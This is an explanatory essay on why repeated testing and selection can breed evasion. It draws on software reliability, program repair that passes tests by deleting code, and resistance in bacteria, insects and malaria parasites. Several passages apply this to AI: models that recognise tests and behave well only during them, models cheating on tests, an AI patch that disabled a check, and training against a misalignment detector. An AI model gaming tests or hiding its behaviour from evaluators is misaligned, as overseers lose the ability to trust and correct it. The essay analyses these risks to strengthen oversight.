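The best-known reliability requirement for civil aircraft is fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. If one critical system only just met this requirement, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems. The requirement formally excluded software faults. Littlewood and Strigini thought it unreasonable to exempt software when engineers quantified the other risks.

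If we count hours instead of runs, the 3/n rule requires three billion hours of testing without a failure, or about 340,000 years. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, did a similar calculation at NASA for a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Waiting for the first failure would take over a million years on average. Testing 10,000 copies at once would reduce this to 114 years, but such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

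Littlewood and Strigini also asked what an observer should believe after a period of perfect operation. They assumed that failures arrive at random at a constant but unknown rate. If the observer starts out with no idea of the rate and then sees t₀ hours without a failure:

chance of no failure in the next t hours = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without failure, the program has a 50% chance of lasting another 1,000 hours and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion more hours must already have seen the program run for a billion hours without failure. Someone who wants a 50% chance of a million hours but will only test for a thousand essentially has to believe, before testing begins, that the program will last a million.

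That belief could come from the record of the method that produced the program. If a method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no prior opinion of it, the chance that it succeeds next time is (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). Ten successes out of ten give about 92%. A developer whose training recipe has produced ten well-behaved AI models could make the same argument. But the argument holds only if the eleventh model resembles the first ten, which is doubtful when the eleventh is much more capable.

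According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international safety standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical class of software, while recognising that demonstrating ultra-high reliability this way is very difficult.

AI developers have an advantage in that they can run thousands of copies of a model at once. To bound the rate of some misbehaviour at one in a million conversations, they need three million realistic conversations in which it never occurs, which may be affordable. But someone still has to decide whether the model misbehaved in each one. Butler and Finelli mention the same problem for flight software, where checking an answer can take much longer than producing it. If an automatic judge wrongly flags one harmless conversation in a thousand, people will have 3,000 flags to check.

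### The pesticide paradox

In the 1990 edition of his textbook *Software Testing Techniques*, the software engineer Boris Beizer described a "pesticide paradox", in which every method of finding or preventing bugs leaves behind subtler bugs that it is ineffective against.

Programmers remove the bugs they find, so the bugs they miss make up more and more of what is left. The name "pesticide paradox" is a little misleading because it suggests that bugs become resistant, and bugs in a program don't breed or change in response to a test.

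Suppose a program has 80 easy bugs and 20 hard ones. Each round of testing finds half of the remaining easy bugs and 1% of the remaining hard ones, and the programmers fix everything they find. After five rounds, about 2.5 easy bugs and 19 hard ones remain on average. The hard bugs have gone from 20% of the total to 88%, although none of them has changed. The test results also overstate the improvement. The first round finds about 40 bugs and the fifth finds fewer than three, a drop of 93%, but the number of bugs in the program has fallen by only 78%.

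Real programs show this pattern too. Littlewood and Strigini describe a command and control system whose estimated mean time to the next failure rose from 289 to 1,054 units of running time between the 40th and the 130th failure. That is less than a fourfold increase, while total testing time grew almost twelvefold. Their explanation is that faults that cause frequent failures tend to show up and get removed first. In some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

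In a smaller example from Butler and Finelli, an experimental program failed on 98% of inputs after programmers had removed one bug, on 0.26% after they had removed three, and on 0.08% after six. If the trend continued, they would have to remove 23 bugs to meet a standard like the one for aircraft, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years.

When tests resemble real use, the bugs that survive are mostly ones that users will rarely encounter, which is probably a large part of why ordinary software works as well as it does. But if the tests differ from real use, a bug that they never reach could affect users every day. Similarly, a developer who retrains a model until it does well on open-ended questions may remove most of the misbehaviour that such questions reveal, but none of the misbehaviour that appears only when the model spends hours working on someone's computer.

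### Searching for a patch that passes

In the examples so far, the people fixing the bugs understood what the program was for. Automated program repair works without that understanding. A repair tool takes a faulty program and a set of tests, at least one of which the program fails, and tries changes to the code until it finds a patch that passes them all. Researchers call such a patch plausible. This is almost literally training against a screen, with a program in place of the model.

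GenProg is the best-known early tool of this kind. It starts with a population of random patches, which delete pieces of code or copy them from elsewhere in the program. It runs the tests on each patched program, favours the patches that pass more tests, then combines and mutates those patches to make the next generation. Its developers reported that it fixed 55 of 105 bugs.

Qi, Long and colleagues (2015), in *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, examined GenProg's patches for 55 bugs. For 37 of the bugs, none of the patches gave the right outputs even on the tests that GenProg had used. Some of the test scripts checked only whether the program ended without reporting an error, so a patch could pass by making the program stop quietly. The other 18 bugs had plausible patches, but only two of them had a correct one.

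Most of the plausible patches worked by deleting functionality. Of GenProg's 110, 104 were equivalent to a single deletion. Some patches removed critical checks or introduced security vulnerabilities. To demonstrate the point, Qi and colleagues built a tool called Kali that could only delete functionality. Kali found plausible patches for 27 of the bugs and correct patches for three, slightly more than GenProg in both cases.

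A related tool, RSRepair, did little better without an evolutionary search that gradually adapts patches to the tests. It generates patches at random and keeps any that pass. Of the 24 bugs its developers said it had fixed, ten had plausible patches and two had correct ones. The numbers are small, but they suggest that the main problem was the supply of candidates rather than the evolutionary search. Patches that delete code are easy to produce, correct patches are rare, and the tests often did not distinguish between them. MacDermott's filtering example had the same weakness when only 1% of the models were aligned.

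Qi and colleagues then reran GenProg with corrected scripts and extra tests that exposed the faults in its earlier patches. It found no patches. The better screen was an improvement because it turned false successes into visible failures, but it did not produce any correct repairs. One likely reason is that GenProg could rarely construct a correct patch. Another tool's search space contained correct patches for 20 of the 105 bugs, and GenProg could reach correct patches for only three of those bugs. Another possible reason is that most of the bugs made only one test fail, so a patch either passed that test or failed it, with no partial result to guide the search.

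Training a neural network differs on both points. The loss usually changes smoothly enough to indicate a direction, and the model has already learned a great deal from human writing. Training may therefore reach better behaviour more easily than GenProg reached a correct patch. MacDermott's example left open whether training would reach better behaviour before it reached a way of evading the detector.

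*Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?* (Smith, Barr and colleagues, 2015) measured how far patches from repair tools depended on the tests used to find them. The researchers collected 998 faulty versions of six small programs from an introductory programming class. Each program had two sets of tests, one written by the instructor from the assignment's requirements and the other generated automatically from a model solution. The repair tools used the instructor's tests to find patches, and the researchers used the generated tests to judge those patches.

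GenProg accepted only patches that passed all the tests it had been given. The median patch passed 75% of the independent tests, and the mean was 69%. When the original program already passed most of its tests, the tools were more likely to break something than to improve the program. More thorough tests led to better patches, as did tests written by a person instead of generated by a machine.

The students overfitted too. When Smith and colleagues judged the students' fixes by the independent tests, they were no better than the tools' fixes. The instructor's versions of the programs were only 13 to 24 lines long, so we can't assume that experienced programmers working on large systems would do the same. Still, the result suggests that anyone who relies heavily on test results without fully understanding the problem may end up with a solution that fits only the tests.

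### Patches written by language models

Language models write much better patches than GenProg did, and researchers often compare the models on SWE-bench Verified. According to Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified*, the benchmark has 500 real problems from 12 open-source Python projects. The model reads a problem description and changes the code, and the benchmark then runs tests associated with the human developers' fix.

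Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025), in *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, examined patches by three AI tools that had passed the benchmark's tests. The benchmark ran only the test files that the human developers had changed in their fix. When Wang and colleagues ran all the project's tests, 7.8% of the passing patches failed. They also used a language model to write tests to reveal differences in behaviour between each AI patch and the human one, and found a difference in 29.6% of cases. Because a difference is not necessarily an error, they inspected a sample by hand and judged 28.6% of those patches certainly incorrect. They estimated that about 11% of all passing patches were wrong.

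One of these came from SymPy, a mathematics library. SymPy is meant to reject points with imaginary coordinates, but in one mode it also rejected points with ordinary coordinates. The human developer corrected the check, while the AI tool switched it off in that mode, which removed the error message but let invalid points through. No test in the benchmark used a point with imaginary coordinates in that mode. GenProg had often done much the same thing by deleting code.

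*SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) has since found more errors by adding tests for code that the existing tests did not reach and for plausible-looking mistakes. The new tests rejected about 20% of previously passing patches from the top 30 AI systems. The leading system's score dropped from 78.8% to 62.2%, and it fell to fifth place. The original tests had therefore overstated how good the systems were and ranked some of them wrongly.

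*Many SWE-bench Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, reports that software maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI-written patches that passed the tests. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 AI contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*. Maintainers also care about things that tests don't measure, so we shouldn't read this as a 50% error rate. METR cautions that the AI systems, unlike human contributors, had no chance to respond to feedback. The systems dated from mid-2024 to late 2025, so newer ones may do better.

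Tests can also reject good code. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* (2026) explains that developers often write tests to check one particular change, so a different solution that is equally good may fail them. For a misalignment detector, such errors would be called false positives. A low score may partly reflect them.

Even the higher estimates of wrong patches are far below GenProg's, where 16 of the 18 bugs with plausible patches had no correct one. One explanation is that language models have learned from a huge amount of human code, so more of the patches they try are good. Another is that the models normally don't see the benchmark's tests, which filter only their finished patches, while GenProg searched against its tests directly. Both probably matter, and these studies cannot separate their effects. Models that do see the tests sometimes cheat on them deliberately, which is closer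 to what people do when they know how they will be measured.

### Proof as an alternative to testing

Software engineers can also use formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program meets its specification, a precise statement of what the program should do. Unlike a test, a proof can cover every input at once. Brucker (2016) notes in *Dijkstra's Aircraft* that full verification is often too expensive, although people have verified complete operating system kernels.

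A well-studied example is the compiler CompCert, which translates code written by people into instructions for a processor. Xavier Leroy and his colleagues wrote it together with a machine-checked proof that the translation preserves the meaning of the original code. In 2011, Xuejun Yang and colleagues at the University of Utah published a study in which they tested CompCert and other C compilers on random programs generated by their tool, Csmith, and looked for cases where the compilers produced different results. They found more than 325 previously unknown bugs, and every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong code without warning. They found bugs in the parts of CompCert that the proof did not cover, but after about six years of processor time they had found no wrong-code errors in the verified middle part.

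One of CompCert's problems came from its description of the processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in an instruction. Littlewood and Strigini had warned in 1993 that better tools can reduce mistakes in proofs, but that even a perfect proof doesn't help if the formal description of the system and its surroundings is wrong. They also wrote that proofs did not yet give almost complete assurance for any kind of practical problem. Later results suggest that this was too pessimistic as a forecast, at least for compilers and kernels.

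It is hard to see how to do the same for alignment. People can specify what each instruction in a compiler's source code means, but nobody has a comparable definition of acceptable behaviour for an AI model that talks to millions of people about anything. Johnson and Butler also argue in *Design for Validation* that formal verification is tractable only if engineers design the system for it, and training produces billions of weights that nobody designed individually. Researchers might still prove narrower properties, such as that the software around a model never lets it send a message without permission, but this would not show what the model is trying to do.

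### Misalignment as a kind of bug

Much of the misalignment that developers have seen so far resembles ordinary bugs. In 2026, an engineer with long experience of verifying chips and self-driving vehicles argued that developers can find and fix most of it with methods similar to those used in these fields. Many of the worst faults there are in the specification, because nobody had thought of the situation. For example, a delivery robot stopped at a crossing and prevented a wheelchair user from getting off the road. No one had written down that a robot could be dangerous while doing nothing. Once people know about such a problem, they can add it to the specification and test many variations of it.

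This seems right about finding the problem, but fixing it may be harder than in ordinary software. A programmer who changes one function can usually see which other parts of the program rely on it, whereas retraining a model can change weights that it uses for many unrelated things. Emergent misalignment, in which narrow finetuning causes misaligned behavior on unrelated topics, is an extreme example. Code repairs can also do unexpected damage. Littlewood and Strigini point out that running the program for a long time after a fix seems to be the only way to be confident that the fix has introduced no new fault. Strictly speaking, the count of perfect runs starts again from zero after every fix. Programmers can reasonably relax this rule a little when they know what a fix touched, but a developer who has retrained a model usually knows much less about what the retraining affected.

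The same 2026 argument includes an exception for strategic deception, in which a model knows it is being evaluated and hides what it would otherwise do. Ordinary bugs don't do this. Some disappear when a programmer attaches a debugging tool, but that is because the tool happens to alter the program's timing, regardless of what the programmer hopes to find.

If a model can recognise tests, the 3/n rule no longer gives a bound on how it behaves in use. Suppose that a model recognises a share r of its tests and always behaves well in those. In the rest, it misbehaves at the same rate p as in real use. The failure rate in testing is then (1 − r) × p, so n tests without a failure only show that:

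p < 3 ÷ [n × (1 − r)]

With 3,000 tests and no recognition, the bound is 0.1%. If the model recognises 90% of the tests, the bound rises to 1%. If it recognises them all, there is no bound, and running more tests doesn't help. The developer would also need to know r, which is hard to measure in a model that hides things.

When tests of ordinary software find fewer and fewer bugs, either the program has become good enough or the tests no longer reach the bugs that remain. When a developer keeps testing and retraining an AI model and finds fewer and fewer problems, a third possibility is that the model has learned to behave differently when tested. These possibilities can be hard to tell apart, because the bugs that survive ordinary testing also seem to occur in unusual conditions.

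One suggestion is to run new kinds of tests on earlier checkpoints. If deception develops gradually, an earlier version may be worse at it, and the developer may see a gap emerge between how the model behaves when it thinks it is being tested and when it doesn't. This is sensible to try, but deception may not develop slowly enough for earlier checkpoints to reveal it.

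## How bacteria and insects become resistant to what kills them

When a farmer sprays a field, the insects that survive become the parents of the next generation. If something in their genes helped them survive, many of their offspring will have it too, so the next spray will kill a smaller share of the insects. This can happen even if the chemical stays the same and no individual insect changes. Apart from GenProg's evolutionary search, nothing in drug trials or software testing involves this kind of inheritance.

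### Survivors and their descendants

*From Petri Dishes to Patients to Populations* (Souque, González Ojeda and Baym, 2024) defines antibiotic resistance as the heritable ability of bacteria to survive exposure to an antibiotic. Bacteria occasionally make mistakes when they copy their DNA, so in a large population inside a patient, a few cells may have a mutation that happens to protect them from a drug. When the patient takes the drug, it kills most of the ordinary cells but few of the protected ones. The protected cells that survive pass the mutation to their daughter cells when they divide. If the patient takes the drug again after the population has regrown, the process repeats, starting with more resistant cells.

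The effect of each round of treatment follows a simple rule:

odds of resistant to susceptible after a round = (survival rate of resistant ÷ survival rate of susceptible) × odds before the round

The arithmetic is the same as in MacDermott's filtering example, except that his developer started each new model from scratch. Bacteria regrow from the survivors, so each round multiplies the odds by the ratio again, and after n rounds they have been multiplied by the ratio to the power of n.

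Suppose that one cell in a million is resistant, that every resistant cell survives treatment, and that 1% of susceptible cells do. The ratio is 100. If both kinds of cell grow equally fast between rounds, the population changes as follows:

| Round | Resistant share before treatment | Share of all cells killed | Resistant share of survivors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0001% | 99% | 0.01% |
| 2 | 0.01% | 99% | 1% |
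| 3 | 1% | 98% | 50% |
| 4 | 50% | 49.5% | 99% |
| 5 | 99% | 1% | 99.99% |

Three rounds bring the resistant cells from one in a million to about half the population, and a fourth brings them to about 99%. The odds that a cell is resistant rise by the same factor each round, but a doctor who judged the drug by the share of bacteria it killed would notice almost nothing for three rounds, and then the drug would seem to fail suddenly.

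A more lethal drug makes resistance spread faster, as long as the resistant cells can survive it. If half of the susceptible cells survive each round, the ratio is only 2, and the resistant cells need about 20 rounds to reach half the population. If only one susceptible cell in 10,000 survives, the resistant cells reach 99% of the population in two rounds.

Population size also matters, because a small population may contain no resistant cells to begin with. If one cell in a million is resistant, a population of 10,000 has about a 1% chance of containing one, while a population of ten million almost certainly does.

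### Luria and Delbrück's fluctuation test

The example assumes that the resistant cell existed before the first treatment. In the early 1940s, biologists still disagreed about whether resistance arises before exposure. They knew that a cloudy bacterial culture clears when a virus kills the bacteria, and often turns cloudy again hours or days later as resistant bacteria grow. Félix d'Herelle and many others thought contact with the virus made some bacteria resistant. Other biologists thought the culture already contained resistant mutants and the virus only killed the rest.

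It was hard to tell which theory was right because researchers could detect resistance only by exposing bacteria to the virus, and both theories predicted that the survivors' offspring would be resistant. Luria and Delbrück (1943), in *Mutations of Bacteria from Virus Sensitivity to Virus Resistance*, found a way to distinguish the theories by how much the number of survivors varied between cultures. They had first tried to measure the proportion of resistant bacteria accurately, but the results differed so much from day to day that they seemed irreproducible. Eventually they realised that one of the theories predicted this variation.

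If the virus causes resistance, every bacterium has the same small chance of becoming resistant at the moment of exposure. The number of survivors then follows a Poisson distribution, which describes counts of rare independent events and has a variance equal to its mean. If mutations happen earlier, while the culture is growing, the number of survivors depends heavily on when they happen. In a culture that doubles ten times, a cell that mutates after eight doublings leaves four resistant descendants, and one that mutates after two leaves 256. Most cultures will have few or no resistant bacteria, and an occasional one will have a huge number, a pattern Luria and Delbrück compared to the payouts of a slot machine.

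To test this, they started many separate cultures, each with only 50 to 500 bacteria so that it was very unlikely to contain a resistant one at the start. They let the cultures grow until full, spread bacteria from each on a plate covered with virus, and counted the visible colonies, each grown from one resistant bacterium. To check that the counting was reliable, they also took ten samples from a single culture. In one such check, the mean was 16.7 colonies and the variance was 15, about what chance alone would produce.

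The number of resistant bacteria varied widely between cultures. In one set of 12 cultures, samples from five had no resistant bacteria, while a sample from another had 303. The mean was about 30 and the variance was 6,620. In a larger experiment with 87 cultures, 29 (a third) had no resistant bacteria, 17 had one, and four had more than 200, with a mean of 28.6. If the virus had caused the resistance, with the same chance for every bacterium, each culture would have had a probability of e^(−28.6), less than one in a trillion, of having no survivors.

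Luria and Delbrück also used the cultures without survivors to estimate the mutation rate. If cultures average m mutations each, the chance that a culture has none is e^(−m). Of the 87 cultures, 29 had no survivors, so e^(−m) = 29/87 and m ≈ 1.1. Each culture had grown to about 240 million bacteria, so they estimated about three mutations to resistance per billion bacteria in each division cycle.

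They concluded that these bacteria had become resistant independently of the virus, but left open whether this was a general rule. They were right to be cautious, because many bacteria have an immune system called CRISPR, which can insert a piece of an invading virus's DNA into the bacterium's genome. Koonin and Wolf (2016), in *Just how Lamarckian is CRISPR-Cas immunity*, explain that this gives the cell and its descendants resistance to that virus, so exposure can sometimes cause heritable resistance directly. About half of bacteria are thought to have such a system, but the strain Luria and Delbrück used had no working one, presumably by chance, according to Greenspan and Kukan (2024), in *Historical Highlight*.

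The original data do not completely rule out some effect of exposure, even in that strain. *Luria-Delbrück, revisited* (Holmes, Ghafari and colleagues, 2017) used computer simulations to compare three explanations of the 1943 results: mutation before exposure, mutation caused by exposure, and a mixture of the two. The data clearly ruled out exposure as the only cause, but the mixture fit them about as well as earlier mutation alone. Exposure can also raise the overall mutation rate. The antibiotic norfloxacin, for example, raises it about tenfold in the gut bacterium *Escherichia coli*, according to Souque and colleagues.

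Outside the laboratory, there is good evidence that resistance often exists before people use the drug or insecticide. Brockhurst, Harrison and colleagues report in *Assessing evolutionary risks of resistance for new antimicrobial therapies* that the bacterium *Staphylococcus aureus* acquired the genes that protect it from methicillin years before doctors started using the drug. Use of methicillin then spread the resistant strains very quickly. Similarly, Nogueira Alves, Elgar and Wedell (2026) report in *Resolving resistance adaptations* that resistance to malathion existed in Australian sheep blowflies before the insecticide was used.

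### How bacteria withstand antibiotics

An antibiotic usually works by attaching to a particular part of a cell and interfering with what that part does. One way to become resistant is to change that part. Rifampicin, a tuberculosis drug, blocks the enzyme that copies DNA into RNA, and a small mutation in the enzyme can prevent the drug from attaching while leaving the enzyme able to work. Similarly, the virus in Luria and Delbrück's experiment could no longer attach to the resistant bacteria. *E. coli* can become resistant to this virus through mutations in either of two proteins in its outer layers, according to *Isolating Escherichia coli strains for recombinant protein production*.

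Bacteria can also get rid of the drug. Many that resist penicillin make beta-lactamase, an enzyme that breaks the drug apart. Other bacteria have pumps in their membranes that push the drug out of the cell, a common form of resistance to tetracycline. A cell that already has such a pump for other purposes can become resistant just by making more of it.

Much of what protects insects from insecticides also existed before people used insecticides. The fruit fly gene Cyp6g1 produces an enzyme that helps break down compounds other than DDT, and versions of the gene that produce more of the enzyme can protect flies from DDT too. Nogueira Alves and colleagues argue that most resistance comes from recruiting or strengthening existing defences, and that attributing it mainly to new mutations is a misconception.

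A bacterium can acquire the genes for these defences from other bacteria, sometimes of a different species, instead of evolving them itself. Many resistance genes are on plasmids, small pieces of DNA that one cell can copy into another through direct contact. Some bacteria take up loose DNA from their surroundings, and viruses occasionally carry bacterial genes between cells by accident. Souque and colleagues note that a single transfer can make a bacterium resistant to several drugs at once, because the genes often sit on the same piece of DNA. Treatment with any one of those drugs then helps preserve resistance to all of them.

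Because bacteria have so many ways to become resistant, a large infection will often contain a mutation that makes them so. Some infections have around ten billion bacteria, and the mutation rate is usually above one in ten billion per DNA letter per generation, so any given single-letter mutation is likely to occur about once per generation somewhere in the infection. Souque and colleagues conclude that when one mutation is enough for resistance, a shortage of mutations does not usually limit it.

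Even so, resistant cells may not take over. Urinary tract infections can also reach ten billion *E. coli*, enough to guarantee thousands of resistant mutants. But Brockhurst and colleagues report that resistance rarely evolves during these infections, because emptying the bladder keeps flushing bacteria out. Resistance to vaccines is also rare. Nogueira Alves and colleagues say this is partly because a vaccinated person's immune system can attack a pathogen before it has become numerous and diverse, and partly because vaccines usually train the immune system to attack several targets at once.

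### What resistance costs

A mutation that protects a cell from a drug may make it worse at other things. An altered enzyme may work more slowly, and a pump uses energy. Biologists call the resulting loss of survival or reproduction in the absence of the drug a fitness cost. When treatment stops, susceptible cells reproduce faster, and the odds start to move the other way:

odds after g generations without the drug = odds before × (1 − c)^g

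Here c is the fraction by which resistance reduces a cell's reproduction in each generation. If resistant cells are 99% of the population when treatment stops, they will take about 87 generations to fall to 1% when c is 10%, and more than 900 when c is 1%. In the earlier example, four rounds of treatment raised them from one in a million to 99%, so losing resistance can take much longer than gaining it.

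When treatment is intermittent, resistance spreads if its advantage during treatment outweighs its disadvantage between treatments. If resistant individuals are 100 times as likely to survive a treatment but reproduce 10% less in each generation without it, resistance will become more common overall unless about 44 or more generations pass between treatments. A smaller disadvantage makes the necessary gap longer.

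Resistance sometimes weakens bacteria enough that a drug stays useful. In laboratory tests, up to two in 100,000 *E. coli* cells are mutants that resist the antibiotic mecillinam. Brockhurst and colleagues judge that drug companies today would stop developing a drug with resistance this common. But resistance is rare in patients, because the mutants do badly in the body. Laboratory tests can also underestimate resistance. The experimental antibiotic GSK2251052 seemed to produce little resistance in the laboratory but failed in clinical trials when bacteria in patients quickly became resistant.

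Resistance may also stop slowing a cell's growth if a second mutation elsewhere in the genome restores normal growth and leaves the resistance intact. Biologists call this a compensating mutation. A cell that has one may no longer be at a disadvantage when the drug is stopped, so its descendants can remain common. Researchers have found compensating mutations in tuberculosis bacteria from patients, and Brockhurst and colleagues report that they contribute to the tuberculosis epidemic by offsetting the disadvantage of resistance to rifampicin.

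This may partly explain why using less of an antibiotic often fails to make resistance rarer, as Souque and colleagues report. Plasmids may be another reason. The resistance genes that bacteria acquire from each other usually reduce fitness less than resistance mutations do, and a plasmid that spreads fast enough between cells can persist even without the drug. Nogueira Alves and colleagues argue that nobody should assume resistance reduces fitness at all, since many of the defences are old and evolution has had a long time to lessen their harmful effects. Their warning is reasonable, but resistance to mecillinam shows that some fitness losses are large. The only way to find out how large they are is to measure them under realistic conditions.

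### Insects on crops that make their own insecticide

The soil bacterium *Bacillus thuringiensis*, or Bt, makes proteins that kill certain insects. Since 1996, farmers have planted maize, cotton and other crops that carry Bt genes and produce these toxins themselves. Insects that feed on such a crop eat the toxin at every meal, and so do their descendants if farmers plant the crop every year. This selects strongly and repeatedly for resistance on a very large scale, and researchers have monitored the results in many countries.

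*Global Patterns of Insect Resistance to Transgenic Bt Crops* (2023) covers the first 25 years of these crops. It divides the monitoring data into 73 cases, each the response of one pest species in one country to one toxin. Cases of practical resistance, meaning resistance in the field that makes the crop less effective and causes problems for pest control, rose from 3 in 2005 to 26 in 2020. In another 17 cases, the pests had evolved some resistance, but there was no sign yet that the crop worked less well. In the remaining 30, the pests were as susceptible as before.

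So resistance is common, but it takes time and does not always develop. Some of the pests in the 30 cases may not have had enough time to become resistant. Still, researchers have found several differences between the pests that became resistant and those that did not.

One difference is whether resistance is dominant or recessive. An insect inherits two copies of most genes, one from each parent. If resistance is recessive, the insect needs two resistant copies to survive on the Bt crop, but if it is fully dominant, one is enough. Suppose that one copy in 1,000 is resistant and that insects mate at random. About one insect in a million will have two resistant copies, while about 2,000 in a million will have at least one, so about 2,000 times as many insects survive at first if resistance is dominant. Farmers plant refuges of ordinary crops nearby to keep enough susceptible insects around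 that a rare insect with two resistant copies will probably mate with one of them. If resistance is recessive, the offspring of that pair cannot survive on the Bt crop.

*Fitness Costs and Incomplete Resistance Associated with Delayed Evolution of Practical Resistance* (Carrière and Tabashnik, 2023) describes an earlier review in which resistance was recessive in six of the nine cases where fewer than 1% of the insects were resistant, and in none of the five cases where practical resistance had evolved. The samples are small, but the results agree with the theory.

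The initial frequency of the resistant gene matters for a similar reason. If resistance is recessive, the share of insects that can survive is the square of the gene's frequency, so a gene that is ten times as common produces 100 times as many survivors in the first generation. If resistance is dominant, it produces only about ten times as many.

The evidence on fitness costs is weaker. From 66 studies of strains bred for resistance in the laboratory, Carrière and Tabashnik report an average cost of 14% in pests that had become resistant in the field and 30% in those that had not. The second figure excludes the sugarcane borer, in which resistance seemed to have no cost, though they think the studies probably underestimated its cost. Including the borer lowers that average to 21%. The difference between the two groups is not statistically significant in either case, though it comes close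 when the borer is excluded. The difference is in the direction one would expect if costs slow resistance, but these figures alone don't establish that they do.

The difference was clearer in how well resistant insects survived on the Bt crop. In pests with practical resistance, resistant strains survived 76% as well on the Bt crop as on the ordinary version, compared with 43% in the other pests. Many insects that count as resistant are thus only partly so, and the toxin still kills some of them, which slows their spread.

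A 15-year study of the cotton bollworm in northern China shows how these factors can work together. Guan, Dai and colleagues (2023), in *Refuges of conventional host plants counter dominant resistance of cotton bollworm*, tracked a largely dominant mutation that makes the bollworm resistant to Bt cotton. Its frequency rose from 0.001 in 2006 to 0.10 in 2016. It was still 0.10 in 2020, although by 2016 the mutation was neither rare nor recessive and researchers expected it to spread quickly.

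Nobody had planned this. For economic reasons, farmers had planted much less cotton and more maize and other crops that the bollworm also eats but that don't contain the toxin. Adjusted for how many insects each kind of plant produces, the share of the bollworm's food plants that acted as a refuge rose from an average of 66% to 85%. Insects with two copies of the mutation are about 36% less fit on ordinary plants, and they also survive less well on Bt cotton than on ordinary cotton. Using these figures, a computer model by Guan and colleagues predicted that the mutation's frequency would be 0.13 in 2020. When the model included no refuge, the frequency passed 0.75 by 2007. The model's match with the field data is good evidence that unexposed insects held the mutation back, although this could change if farmers started planting Bt maize or if a mutation appeared that reduced fitness less.

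### Cockroaches that avoid the bait

The insects and bacteria described so far survived exposure to the poison. Pests can also evolve to avoid it. People often control German cockroaches with baits that mix an insecticide with sugar, typically including glucose, which most cockroaches like. After years of baiting, some populations stopped eating the bait.

Wada-Katsumata, Silverman and Schal (2013) explained how this works in *Changes in Taste Neurons Support the Emergence of an Adaptive Behavior in Cockroaches*. Cockroaches, like many animals, have nerve cells that respond to sweet substances and prompt eating, and others that respond to bitter substances and stop it. In the cockroaches that refused the bait, glucose also activated the bitter-sensing cells, so they avoided glucose whether or not it contained insecticide.

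Cockroaches inherit the aversion to glucose, so they don't have to learn that the bait is dangerous. Where bait is common, cockroaches that dislike glucose live longer and have more offspring, just as resistant bacteria do in a treated patient. But the insecticide would still kill these cockroaches if they swallowed it. A researcher who tested for resistance by applying the poison directly could find that it worked perfectly and miss why the bait had failed.

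### The conditions for resistance

Resistance spreads in bacteria and insects when the following conditions all hold. Readers can use the same list to check whether training an AI model against a detector could produce evasion in a similar way.

1. Some members of the population have a trait that helps them get past the treatment, or new members with such a trait keep appearing. The trait can be a way of avoiding the treatment as well as a way of surviving it.
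2. The treatment removes members without the trait more often than members with it, and it leaves some of the latter alive.
3. Survivors pass the trait on, either to their offspring or to others around them.
4. The population regrows mainly from the survivors and meets the same treatment again, often enough for the advantage to build up.
5. The advantage during treatment outweighs any cost of the trait at other times, or a further change removes that cost.
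6. Too few susceptible members arrive from untreated places to dilute the trait as fast as the treatment concentrates it.

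## How pathogens come to evade the tests that look for them

In the previous examples, the drug or insecticide itself killed the susceptible bacteria or insects. A diagnostic test only helps a doctor decide whom to treat, but some pathogens appear to have spread because common tests could not detect them. These cases are probably the closest biological parallels to a misalignment detector, because its result also has no effect until a developer acts on it.

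### Why an undetected strain gains an advantage

Suppose two strains of a bacterium spread equally easily and the same antibiotic cures both, but the standard test detects only one of them. Doctors give the antibiotic only to people who test positive, so people with the detectable strain stop infecting others, while people with the other strain test negative and remain infectious. The undetected strain therefore infects more people per case, even though it isn't resistant to the antibiotic, just as the bait-avoiding cockroaches weren't resistant to the insecticide.

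In an invented example, an untreated infection lasts a year on average, and testing and treatment reduce this to six months for the detectable strain. If infections end at constant rates, the odds that a case belongs to the undetected strain change as follows:

odds after t years = odds at the start × e^(τt)

Here τ is the extra rate at which testing and treatment end detectable infections, which is one per year in the example. The odds rise about 2.7-fold each year, so an undetectable strain that starts at 1% of cases makes up half of them after about 4.6 years. The odds compound as they do for resistant bacteria, but this strain's whole advantage comes from doctors treating the other strain and not it. The advantage would disappear if doctors treated everyone with symptoms, whatever the test result. It would grow if they tested more people and treated them sooner but still relied on the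 same test.

### Malaria parasites without HRP2

*Plasmodium falciparum* is the parasite that causes most malaria deaths. Clinics without a laboratory usually diagnose it with a rapid test, a strip that shows a line if a drop of blood contains a particular parasite protein. Most rapid tests used in Africa detect histidine-rich protein 2, or HRP2. HRP2 was a good choice because it is abundant in the blood, antibodies can bind to it at many points, and other malaria species don't make it. But the parasite can survive without pfhrp2, the gene for HRP2. A related gene, pfhrp3, produces a similar protein that sometimes triggers the test too, so parasites are most likely to escape detection if they have lost both genes. Researchers first described such parasites in 2010, in patients from Peru.

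Ethiopia introduced rapid tests in 2004, and its policy requires health workers to confirm malaria with a microscope or a rapid test before they treat it. *Plasmodium falciparum is evolving to escape malaria rapid diagnostic tests in Ethiopia* (Feleke, Reichert and colleagues, 2021) reports on 12,572 people who came to 108 health facilities with malaria symptoms in 2017 and 2018. Each person took two rapid tests. Both detected HRP2, and one also detected the parasite's version of the enzyme lactate dehydrogenase (LDH). If a person's blood tested positive for LDH but negative for HRP2 on both tests, the parasites might have lost pfhrp2.

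Of the 2,714 people who tested positive for *P. falciparum* on at least one strip, 361 (13.3%) had this pattern. The researchers ran genetic tests on samples from 176 of these people and could not find pfhrp2 in 128 (73%). Multiplying the two shares gives 9.7% (95% confidence interval 8.5% to 11.1%), their estimate of the proportion of infections that HRP2 tests would miss because of the deletion. The estimate was 14.9% in the Tigray region, 11.5% in Amhara and 1.1% in Gambella. These figures probably understate how common the deletion is, because they leave out parasites that had lost pfhrp2 but still triggered a test through the related protein.

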